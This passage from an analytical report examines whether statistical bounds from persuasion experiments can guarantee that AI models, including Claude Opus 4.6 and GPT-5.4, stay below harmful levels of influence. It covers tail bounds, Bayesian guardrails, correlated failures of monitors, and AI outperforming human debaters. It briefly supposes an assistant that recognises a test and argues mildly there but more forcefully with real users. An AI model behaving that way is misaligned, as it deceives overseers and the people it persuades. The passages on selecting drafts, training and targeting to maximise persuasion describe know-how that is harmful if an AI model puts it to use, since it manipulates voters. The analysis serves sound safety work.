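Without the normal curve, one can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. If the standard deviation is σ, the probability of exceeding the mean by k or more is at most

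$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2} = \frac{2.12^2}{2.12^2 + 9.3^2} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 in 100. This is more than 8,000 times the normal figure, from the same mean and the same variance.

Cantelli's limit is the tightest possible given only a mean and standard deviation, because some distribution always reaches it. In this case, that distribution has about one advertisement in twenty shifting the vote by 10 points and all the others shifting it by 0.2. Its mean and standard deviation match the estimates exactly, though this seems an odd way for advertising to work.

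Less extreme distributions fall in between:

| Assumed distribution of true effects | Range that holds 95 percent of effects, in points | Probability of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −3.5 to 4.9 | 6 in a million |
| Student's t, 57 degrees of freedom (as in the prediction interval) | −3.5 to 4.9 | 25 in a million |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom, same standard deviation as the normal | −3.2 to 4.6 | 2,400 in a million |
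| Any distribution with this mean and variance (Cantelli) | – | At most 49,000 in a million |

Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The first three distributions have nearly the same 95 percent range, so a researcher could hardly tell them apart from a few dozen advertisements. Even under the heavy-tailed distribution in the third row, only about one advertisement in 420 reaches 10 points, and 59 experiments would have a 13 percent chance of including one. The reassuring figure of six in a million therefore comes from the assumed shape of the tail, and the data do little to support it.

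The normal figure is also very sensitive to τ. It rises from six in a million to about 1,300 in a million if τ is 3 points instead of 2. An error of one point in τ is quite possible. For the Swayable advertisements of 2018, Hewitt and colleagues estimated τ at 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.0, even though they had more advertisements to work with. For their 2020 presidential advertisements, where τ was only 0.3, a normal curve puts the probability of a 10-point effect below one in 10^100, which is too small to be credible for human behaviour, however good the experiments.

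We can expect normal errors within a single experiment because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many people's answers tends towards a normal distribution. But the theorem doesn't imply that true effects are normally distributed across messages. Liu, Al Amer and colleagues (2023), in *The normality assumption on between-study random effects was questionable*, tested whether true effects were normally distributed across studies in 7,667 medical meta-analyses with at least ten studies each. They rejected normality in 16 percent of those with yes-or-no outcomes and in 26 percent of the others.

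Those shares are hard to interpret because the test wrongly rejects normality 10 percent of the time and often misses real departures from it. After roughly correcting for both problems, Liu and colleagues estimate that true effects are not normally distributed in 10 to 28 percent of the first group and 30 to 80 percent of the second.

Internet companies run thousands of experiments on changes to their products, so their data provide evidence about much rarer effects. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports heavy tails in data from Bing, Facebook and eBay. For Bing, the best-fitting t-distribution has about 1.3 degrees of freedom. Doubling a threshold far out in such a tail reduces the probability of exceeding it by a factor of only about 2.5. Under the normal curve for the 2016 advertisements, raising the threshold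 from 10 points to 20 reduces the probability by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

A t-distribution with two or fewer degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so Cantelli's inequality does not apply to it. Effects on the vote have finite variance because they can't exceed 100 points. But if most of that variance came from rare, very strong messages, a few dozen experiments would probably miss them, and the estimate of τ would be far too small. No one has shown that persuasion effects have such heavy tails, and the Bing data come from changes to a search engine, not political messages. Still, the data are a reason not to assume thin tails without checking, which would take thousands of precise experiments.

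Better statistics can help only a little. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption* reviews some models that don't require true effects to be normally distributed and compares them in simulations. But 59 cases are too few for any model to establish what happens once in a million. The usual checks on prediction intervals don't address this problem either. For example, *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) tests a new method on 5,000 simulated meta-analyses per scenario, all with normally distributed true effects.

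### Counting clean cases

A third method ignores the size of the effects and only counts how many reach the threshold. Suppose researchers have tested n messages and none had an effect of 10 points or more. If the true share of such messages is p, and the tested messages are independent draws from the population, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

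$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3 percent, but not one of 1 or 2 percent. The paper gives the rule for series of more than 30 operations.

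The upper limit is about 5 percent for 59 clean advertisements, and would be about 0.5 percent for the 617 in the Swayable archive. The 5 percent limit happens to equal the one from Cantelli's inequality, and is about 9,000 times as high as the figure from the normal curve. It is more credible than the normal figure because the counting method doesn't use the mean, the variance or the normal curve.

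Experimenters cannot count true effects because every estimate contains noise. Hewitt and colleagues stress that they can't observe the true effect of any advertisement in the archive. In the 2016 experiments, the standard error of the average implies an error of roughly 4 to 5 points for a single advertisement. With an error that large, about one in 59 advertisements would have an estimated effect of at least 10 points by chance, even if every true effect were 0.7 points.

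Underestimates matter more for safety. An advertisement with a true effect of 10 points will have an estimate below 10 about half the time, so at worst the experiments miss half of the violations. If no estimate is above 10, the limit is therefore 6/n instead of 3/n, or about 10 percent for 59 advertisements and 1 percent for 617.

The numbers of cases are also too high. According to the shares that Hewitt and colleagues report, only about 560 of the 617 advertisements had a measure of vote choice. They came from 51 campaigns, and advertisements from the same campaign may be strong or weak for the same reasons. If they were so alike that each campaign counted as a single case, the limit would be 3/51, or about 6 percent. The correct limit is presumably between 0.5 and 6 percent, but we can't tell where from the count alone.

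The limit applies to the underlying rate, but people sometimes misread it as a forecast. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticise treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, 59 cases without a violation still leave a 6 percent chance of more than three violations in the next 59.

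It can also be a mistake to use a cautious limit as the best estimate in a later calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative. For example, a health ministry that treated a limit of 0.5 percent as the actual rate would expect 5,000 violations in a million conversations. It might then withhold an assistant that causes none and would have corrected many dangerous beliefs about medicines. The paper recommends stating what one already believes about the rate and then using the full range of uncertainty. That is sensible advice for a decision, but a guarantee has to hold even if those prior beliefs are wrong.

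### From one message to a million conversations

An assistant's developer needs a bound for the whole deployment. If conversations are independent and each has a probability ε of a violation, the chance of no violation in n conversations is (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, a million conversations have about a 37 percent chance of no violation and a 63 percent chance of at least one. To keep the chance of any violation below 5 percent, ε would have to be about one in 20 million.

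Testing can't establish rates that low. By the rule of three, it would take 3 million clean cases to show that ε is below one in a million, and 60 million to show that it is below one in 20 million. The Swayable experiments used about 800 participants per advertisement, so even the one-in-a-million bound would need about 2.4 billion participants.

The normal curve would give a much smaller ε, but the guarantee would then depend on extrapolating the curve to events thousands of times rarer than any experiment could have detected.

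Independence between conversations is also doubtful, because a million conversations with one assistant share the same model, the same instructions and often the same mistakes, whereas human advisers differ in their habits and opinions. In the British experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version, and an update like that affects every user on the same day.

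Dependence makes a violation somewhere less likely but can make the outcome much worse. In the extreme case, either every conversation is a violation or none is. With a million conversations and ε at one in a million, the chance of any violation falls from 63 percent under independence to one in a million, but if it happens, there are a million violations. The expected number is one in both cases. A bound on the expected number therefore still holds under dependence, but a bound on the chance of a disaster affecting thousands of people does not.

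The same problem affects safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². Two monitors that each miss one manipulative message in a thousand would then both miss only one in a million. But monitors trained on the same persuasion experiments will probably miss the same messages, so the rate at which both fail could stay close to one in a thousand.

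A deployment can also do damage without any violation. Suppose a conversation shifts each reader by a small common amount, the model's lean, plus an individual amount that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaged over a million readers, the individual part shrinks to about 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points, but the lean doesn't shrink. By the law of large numbers, the average shift therefore becomes more predictable as readers are added, and it approaches the lean.

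A very small lean can change the result of a close election. If an assistant talked to a million voters and made each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote for one candidate, that candidate would gain about 1,000 votes, nearly twice George W. Bush's margin in Florida in 2000. Each conversation would be far below a 10-point limit, so an election authority would need a separate and much tighter bound on the average shift. A simple two-group experiment would need about 4 million people per group to detect such a small lean reliably.

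### What has to stay the same

All of these calculations assume exchangeability: the new case has to come from the same population as the old ones. IntHout and colleagues make this a condition of any conclusion from a prediction interval. For persuasion, it covers at least five premises:

- The outcome is the same. The 2016 bound applies to stated voting intention straight after an advertisement, and gives no limit on donations, petitions or votes months later.
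- The dose is the same. Coppock and colleagues note that they measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and that they can't say how effects add up.
- The readers come from the same population. The participants were American members of a survey panel. On average, 42 percent of those who started a survey didn't finish it, and the researchers used weights to correct for the kinds of people who dropped out.
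- The persuader is the same. Professionals made the 2016 advertisements for presidential campaigns and their allies, with the tools of the time.
- People choose the messages in the same way. Coppock and colleagues picked prominent advertisements each week, using data on purchases of airtime and news coverage. Thirty of the tests attacked Donald Trump and three promoted him, so this was not a random sample even of that year's advertising.

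Even the 2016 experiments may not be exchangeable. In one analysis by Coppock and colleagues, the effect on the vote fell by 0.9 points per month during the campaign. If that trend is real, the pooled interval is too low for an advertisement in March and too high for one in October.

More data can't correct a false premise. Ten times as many advertisements from 2016 would lower the count-based limit from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, but the limit would still apply only to advertisements from 2016. The probability that the premises are false has to be added to the bound. If an expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance that next year's messages come from a different population, a calculated risk of six in a million adds almost nothing to that 10 percent.

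### A cautious Bayesian bound

A verifier might instead consider several theories of how people respond to text and rely on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops bounds of this kind for a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it.

They describe a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world, where one unknown member is right. If the committee acts on the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability. The committee can drop theories that fit the evidence badly. In the Bayesian version, each theory starts with a prior probability, which observations raise or lower to give a posterior probability.

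The simplest result covers independent observations from a fixed distribution. For each theory, the verifier multiplies the theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, the probability of harm predicted by that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The result does not give the number of observations needed.

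A second result does not assume independence, so it suits an assistant whose users and topics change. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm prediction among the remaining theories is a valid upper bound at every point in time.

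For the advertisements, suppose a verifier considers only three theories, all equally plausible beforehand, and records only whether each true effect reached 10 points. Effects follow the normal curve in the first theory and the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom in the second. In the third, one advertisement in twenty has an effect of 10 points, as in Cantelli's worst case. If δ is 5 percent, α has to be just below 1.7 percent.

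After 59 clean tests, the third theory still has a posterior probability of about 2.6 percent, which is too high for the verifier to discard it, so the bound is 5 percent. After 617 clean tests, the third theory's probability is negligible, but the second theory still has 19 percent, so the bound is 0.24 percent. This is half the limit that the rule of three gives for the same data. The improvement comes entirely from the choice of theories. By listing only three, the verifier ruled out other rates in advance, such as 0.4 percent of advertisements having such effects, even though 617 clean tests could easily occur at that rate.

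Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. When it isn't, the posterior in the independent case settles on whichever listed theories are closest to the truth overall. Such a theory could fit the ordinary advertisements very well and still be badly wrong about the rare strong ones. The Bayesian approach therefore doesn't solve the tail problem, though it requires the verifier to write down which tails they consider possible.

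Keeping more theories on the list makes the guarantee safer but the assistant less useful. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α close to zero, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 percent chance of causing one.

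For a chat assistant, the most cautious theory is again that the reader does whatever a text suggests, and a few thousand clean experiments would not make that theory implausible for every reader. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating posterior probabilities for realistic theories. They also leave building a process that supplies data about harm to future work. Persuasion experiments could supply some of that data if they measured harmful outcomes.

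### Can tests support a guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues would object that all of these bounds rest on testing, and that conditions may change after the test, as they can for autonomous cars. They expect such changes with AI, because using powerful systems is likely to create new situations. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. For example, an assistant could argue mildly in a persuasion experiment and much more forcefully with real users, and the measured effects would then be weak evidence of its influence.

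Dalrymple and colleagues propose instead to verify the system against a world model. Answering the objection that the world may be too complex to model, they concede that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. They argue that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A model of how readers respond has to be estimated from observations of readers, so it can't avoid the uncertainty in the persuasion data. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that a verifier may have to use weaker models for social behaviour than for machines.

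This reply is fair, and it means persuasion experiments could have a place in a guaranteed-safe system. However, engineers who rely on tests usually also have a theory they can use to judge how far the results generalize. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers can now test a steel beam and predict how it will behave in a bridge that nobody has built yet.

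Persuasion research has no comparable theory. Hewitt and colleagues' main hypotheses about what makes an advertisement work, combined, explained between 0 and 32 percent of the variation in effects on the vote, depending on the election. A verifier therefore can't calculate from old results how to adjust a bound for a new kind of message, and has to test the new messages on people.

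## Does the bound hold for a new persuader or for messages selected to persuade?

The arrival of language models is a natural test of the exchangeability premise. A bound fitted to the political advertisements of 2016 would have covered the effect of chatbots on American votes in 2024, but mainly because it was loose. A bound fitted to human persuaders would have failed, because it would have implied that a new persuader had less than one chance in a thousand of matching the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

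Someone who writes many messages and uses only the best also breaks the premise. A verifier who knows the number of drafts and the shape of the tail can calculate a correction for this, but no such correction exists for training that makes every draft more persuasive.

### From advertisements to conversations

The test is fair only if it measures both persuaders' effects on the same outcome. Policy conversations and presidential advertisements differ in subject as well as persuader, since the conversations move agreement with a policy by about 9 points and the advertisements move voting intention by less than 1 point. Comparing effects on votes for a named candidate is fairer.

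The 2016 experiments of Coppock and colleagues imply a 95 percent range of −3.5 to 4.9 percentage points of the vote for the effect of a new advertisement. Lin and colleagues asked people before and after a chatbot conversation whom they would vote for that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump model. Both changes are well inside the range. In Canada, the share choosing Carney rose by 5.0 points, just outside the range, and the share choosing Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the model was free to use facts.

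These before-and-after changes were measured without a control group, so they may include shifts that the argument didn't cause. Halving the gap between the groups that heard opposing models gives 4.2 and 4.9 points in Canada and 4.7 and 3.1 in Poland. All four are inside the range, although one is at its edge.

The 2020 presidential advertisements in the Swayable archive give a much narrower range, from 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–100 rating of how likely people were to vote for the candidate. On the similar preference scale that Lin and colleagues used, each American chatbot moved people by about 1.4 points, close to the upper limit of that range. The Canadian and Polish chatbots moved them by about 5 points, more than three times the limit. The bound probably failed there partly because the candidates were less familiar.

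David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion operates on a different scale from advertising. For American votes, the data support Rand's more modest claim. The chatbots did better than the average advertisement, but not better than a strong one could have done if τ really was 2 points in 2016.

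A bound based on measured effects holds for a new persuader when it is too wide to be of much use. The best matched comparison on policy is the experiment by Chen and colleagues on in-state tuition, where a video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and chatbots raised it by 20.3. We can't calculate a range from one video because it doesn't show how much effects vary between videos. But if τ for such videos were about half their average effect, as it was for the Swayable advertisements, the range would be about 0 to 27 points, which easily includes the chatbots' effect.

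### From human persuaders to AI

Until about 2024, a bound fitted to human writers would have held for models too. Bai and colleagues found that messages from GPT-3-era models and from ordinary people had about the same effect. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared messages from 24 models with human-written ones that had persuaded people in earlier research. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

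Conversations with newer models gave a different result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The persuasive AI was one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

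The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research on them. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top performers in these three groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

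| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates (for 275 people, since 43 debaters took part twice) exceeded the AI's effect, which was 13.9 points in this analysis. The highest was 9.9. This is partly due to the method, which pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average because individual estimates are noisy. In the first experiment, a debater had only about 18 conversations. Without that adjustment,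 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's effect. Chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

The researchers then fitted a normal curve to the persuaders in each group, much as a verifier would. According to these curves, a new persuader from any of the groups has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being more persuasive than the AI. That may well be right for new debaters or canvassers, but a bound based on these curves fails if the reader's next conversation partner is a language model.

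A heavier tail would not have fixed the bound. It would have made an exceptional debater more likely, but still rare, whereas a company that has an exceptionally persuasive model can use it in every conversation.

### Why the human bound failed

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by an estimated 1.0 points (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is not distinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

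When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length in one arm of the experiment, its lead disappeared. The models normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. With the AI limited in this way, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The exchangeability premise therefore seems to have failed because models can write so much so quickly, not because they argue in some way that people can't. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent.

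This mechanism is less certain than the result. The researchers did not randomise the number of claims, and Chen and colleagues found no detectable link between persuasion and citing sources and numbers. The slowed AI also differed from the normal one in both speed and length, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A developer could still make the human data more relevant by limiting how much an assistant writes on contested subjects. The bound would not be low, because the slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved agreement by nearly 10 points. A 50-word answer that takes a minute and a half to arrive would also be little help to someone who wants to understand a pension scheme.

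The AI's lead was even larger when the outcome was money. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

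Typed conversation with strangers may not show human persuaders at their best. The platform disabled pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their results may not extend to persuaders the reader already knows and trusts. A bound fitted to doctors' influence on their own patients might have been high enough to cover the AI, but it would also have allowed for a great deal of influence.

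The gap between the AI and the human persuaders was much smaller months later. In September 2026, the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. At least for a single conversation, a bound on lasting opinion change fitted to human persuaders would therefore have been too low by 1 or 2 points rather than 5 or 6.

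### A forecast that persuasion would level off

Some evidence in 2024 suggested that models would not become much more persuasive. In a scaling study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved agreement by 5.8 points. The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), adding about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase.

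Hackenburg and colleagues described the returns to model size as sharply diminishing. Each further gain in persuasiveness requires ten times as many parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the largest models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

A logarithmic curve never reaches a ceiling, however. The forecast of an "imminent ceiling" depends on another analysis, in which Hackenburg and colleagues scored messages on whether they were legible, on topic and on the correct side of the issue. After they adjusted for this score, model size was no longer significantly related to persuasion. The largest models already had perfect scores, so further growth seemed to offer little. The researchers put the ceiling at about 12 points for the average message. They warned that their explanation was tentative because they had not randomised size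 or the score, and that models trained to persuade might exceed the ceiling.

The forecast has held up fairly well for short written messages. In the 2025 British policy experiments, 200-word messages by GPT-4o and the apparently much larger GPT-4.5 had similar effects, both well below the ceiling. But people were soon having conversations with models, and the effects of these conversations exceeded 12 points.

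Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments also showed that model size was the wrong variable to track, because a change in post-training made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive. The 2024 forecast assumed that developers would change little besides the size of their models. A bound based on that forecast would have relied on the same assumption and failed within about a year.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

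A writer can also exceed a bound without becoming any more skilled, by producing many messages and using only the strongest. Suppose that true effects follow a normal curve with average μ and standard deviation τ, and that a campaign can identify the best of n independent messages. Its expected effect is

$$\mu + \tau c_n, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \, dz$$

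where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The term nφ(z)Φ(z)^(n−1) is the probability density for one message being at z while the other n − 1 are below it. The factor c_n is about 1.5 for 10 messages, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. It grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so each additional draft adds less than the one before.

The table applies this to the Swayable figures from Hewitt and colleagues. The average was 2.3 points and τ was 1.4 points in 2018, compared with 0.8 and 0.3 for the 2020 presidential race. The last column uses the 2018 average and τ with a heavy-tailed t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom instead of the normal curve.

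| Messages to choose from | 2018 downballot, in points | 2020 presidential, in points | 2018 with heavy tails, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 2.0 | about 27 |

If a campaign in 2018 had drafted 100 advertisements and run the most persuasive one, its effect would probably have been above the 95 percent range for a single advertisement, which ends at about 5 points. Every draft comes from the population that the range describes, but the campaign picks the best draft rather than a random one. If a single message has probability p of exceeding a limit, the best of n independent messages exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2.5 percent and 100 drafts, that probability is 92 percent.

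A verifier can correct for this by multiplying p by n, which never understates the risk, even when the drafts are similar. For the 2016 advertisements, the normal curve gave a probability of six in a million for an effect of 10 points, so the corrected limit on the probability that the best of 10,000 such advertisements has that effect is 6 percent. But the verifier has to know n, and a campaign has no reason to reveal how many drafts it discarded.

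The correction also makes the shape of the tail more important. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 adds about 2 points in 2018 under the normal distribution and about 19 under the heavy-tailed one. It is hard to tell these distributions apart with a few dozen experiments, but a persuader with 10,000 drafts would get very different results depending on which one is right.

### Imperfect tests make selection weaker

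Campaigns can't observe true effects, so they have to choose by estimates. If each estimate has a standard error s, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and on average only a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The expected true effect of the chosen message is therefore

$$\mu + c_n \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

Swayable showed each 2018 advertisement to 479 people on average. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points, s would be 35/√479, or 1.6 points. This leaves out error in the shared control group, which shifts all the estimates equally and so doesn't affect the ranking. The winner among 100 advertisements would then have an estimated effect of 7.6 points but a true effect of 4.6. If the tests were perfect, the winner's true effect would be 5.8 points.

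Noise reduces the gain from choosing the best message more when the messages have similar effects. For the 2020 presidential advertisements, Swayable had 717 viewers for each advertisement and could adjust for their party and their opinion of Trump. If this reduced the unexplained standard deviation to 20 points, the standard error s would be 0.75 points. Choosing the best-testing of 100 advertisements would then raise the expected effect from 0.8 to 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 if there were no noise.

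Testing advertisements and selecting among them can still gain a campaign many votes. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that pay $15,000 to produce an advertisement and $2.50 for each person who tests it. They found that these campaigns should spend about 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on producing and testing alternatives. With a $5 million budget, this added about 15,200 votes to the 25,000 expected without testing. With $1 million, it added about 1,600. These figures assume that effects measured in surveys shrink in the field by the same proportion for every advertisement, which nobody has tested.

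Language models make drafts almost free, but testing them still costs money. At $2.50 a person and 479 people per message, testing 10,000 drafts would cost about $12 million. A persuader with that many drafts would probably use a model to predict which ones work, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the British experiments. They suggest that this helped commercial models less than open ones because the commercial models' replies were too similar, which corresponds to a small τ in the formula.

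Messages written by AI leave more room for selection. In the 2024 scaling study, the standard deviation of true effects across individual messages was 3.4 points, after allowing for differences between issues and between models. If tests could measure each message's effect perfectly, the best of 100 messages from an average-sized model would move agreement by about 14 points, and the best of 10,000 by about 19. The 12-point ceiling applied to the average message, so selection could have exceeded it without larger models or conversations.

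### Training changes the distribution

More drafts bring slowly diminishing gains because they all come from the same distribution. Training can shift the whole distribution, and then the values of μ and τ from the old experiments no longer apply. A conversation with the updated GPT-4o was more persuasive on average, even without any selection.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to separate the effects of different kinds of training. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. They trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which made it comply fully with requests, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, giving the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and training it to prefer the one that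 had changed more minds.

The experiment, published in October 2026, had 835 American participants. Each read texts on ten issues, which were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of its three stages. All the model-written texts were tailored to the reader's profile. Attitudes changed 73 percent more with the model trained on persuasive arguments than with the model trained only on conspiracy pages (d = 0.30). Preference optimisation added almost nothing (d = 0.03). These effects are in standard deviations of people's average attitude change across the ten issues, not of the attitudes themselves, so the 0.30 isn't comparable with standardised effects from most other persuasion experiments.

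This is weak evidence about training in general. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register the study in advance, and they tested only one model per stage, so the results may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than the neutral ones (d = −0.01), although GPT-4 Turbo was clearly persuasive in the much larger scaling study. If training on conspiracy pages had made the model worse at writing an ordinary argument, some of the 73 percent may be recovery of that ability.

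The British experiments found nearly the reverse. Training on successful conversations produced no detectable gain, but choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion did. The methods and starting models differ enough that both results could be right. But a verifier who knows only that a developer used "supervised fine-tuning" or "preference optimisation" can't tell how far the distribution has moved, and has to measure the new model.

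A verifier could instead treat each new model version as a draw from a population of versions. In the last of the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured average effects of 8.6, 9.1, 10.5 and 11.8 points for four commercial versions. Ignoring measurement error in these estimates and assuming that versions' effects follow a normal distribution gives a 95 percent prediction interval of about 5 to 15 points for the next version's average. That interval includes the 13.9 points that later models reached against human persuaders on a very similar outcome, even though the later models all used the most persuasive prompt and the earlier ones used a mixture of prompts.

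The interval is wide because it rests on only four versions, two of them of GPT-4o. More versions would narrow it if developers kept training models in roughly the same way. But all four were general-purpose assistants, so we can't use the interval to predict the effect of a model that a campaign trains on the results of its own conversations with voters.

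## Does fitting the message to the reader break the bound?

In the experiments behind these bounds, researchers usually assign messages to readers at random. A real persuader can instead send each reader the message most likely to work on that reader. In principle, this can produce a large shift even if each message has no effect on average.

Targeting by age, party or personality has usually added little to a good general message, and a verifier could account for most of the gain by widening the bound somewhat. Widening won't help if a persuader looks for readers who are unusually easy to harm, because experiments on general samples include too few of them.

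### Why matching beats random assignment

Suppose message A moves half of all readers by +6 points and the other half by −6, while message B does the reverse. Both messages would have an average effect of zero in a randomised experiment, so a bound fitted to those averages would be close to zero. But someone who knows which half each reader belongs to can send A to the first half and B to the second, moving everyone by +6 points.

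With d(i, m) again standing for the effect of message m on reader i, the general rule is

$$\operatorname{mean}_i\Big[\max_m d(i,m)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_m\Big[\operatorname{mean}_i d(i,m)\Big]$$

The right side is the effect of sending everyone the message that works best on average, which a randomised experiment can estimate. The left side is the effect of sending each reader the message that works best on them. The left side can't be smaller, because each reader's best message moves them at least as far as the message that is best on average.

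The gain comes from different readers responding best to different messages. If A and B both moved the same half of readers by +6 and the other half by −6, effects would vary just as much, but matching would gain nothing.

The effect of fitting the message to the reader also depends on how well the persuader can predict which message each reader will respond to. If she correctly guesses which half a reader belongs to with probability q, the average shift in the first example is 6(2q − 1) points. That is 6 points if she always guesses correctly, but only 1.2 points if she is right 60 percent of the time.

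With more messages, the calculation resembles the one for choosing the best of many drafts. Suppose n messages have the same average effect, and each reader's response to each message departs from that average by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation ω. If the persuader's predictions of these departures correlate with the true ones at r, matching adds about r × ω × c_n points, where c_n is the same factor as before (about 1.5 for ten messages). If ω is 5 points, perfect predictions would add 7.7 points with ten messages, and predictions with r = 0.2 would add 1.5.

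There is some evidence that ω is small for political messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research in which messages sway people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits. The 2016 advertisements, for example, worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents. This research can only rule out differences between the groups that researchers compared. Readers within each party might still differ a lot, and a persuader with better data than the researchers could exploit that.

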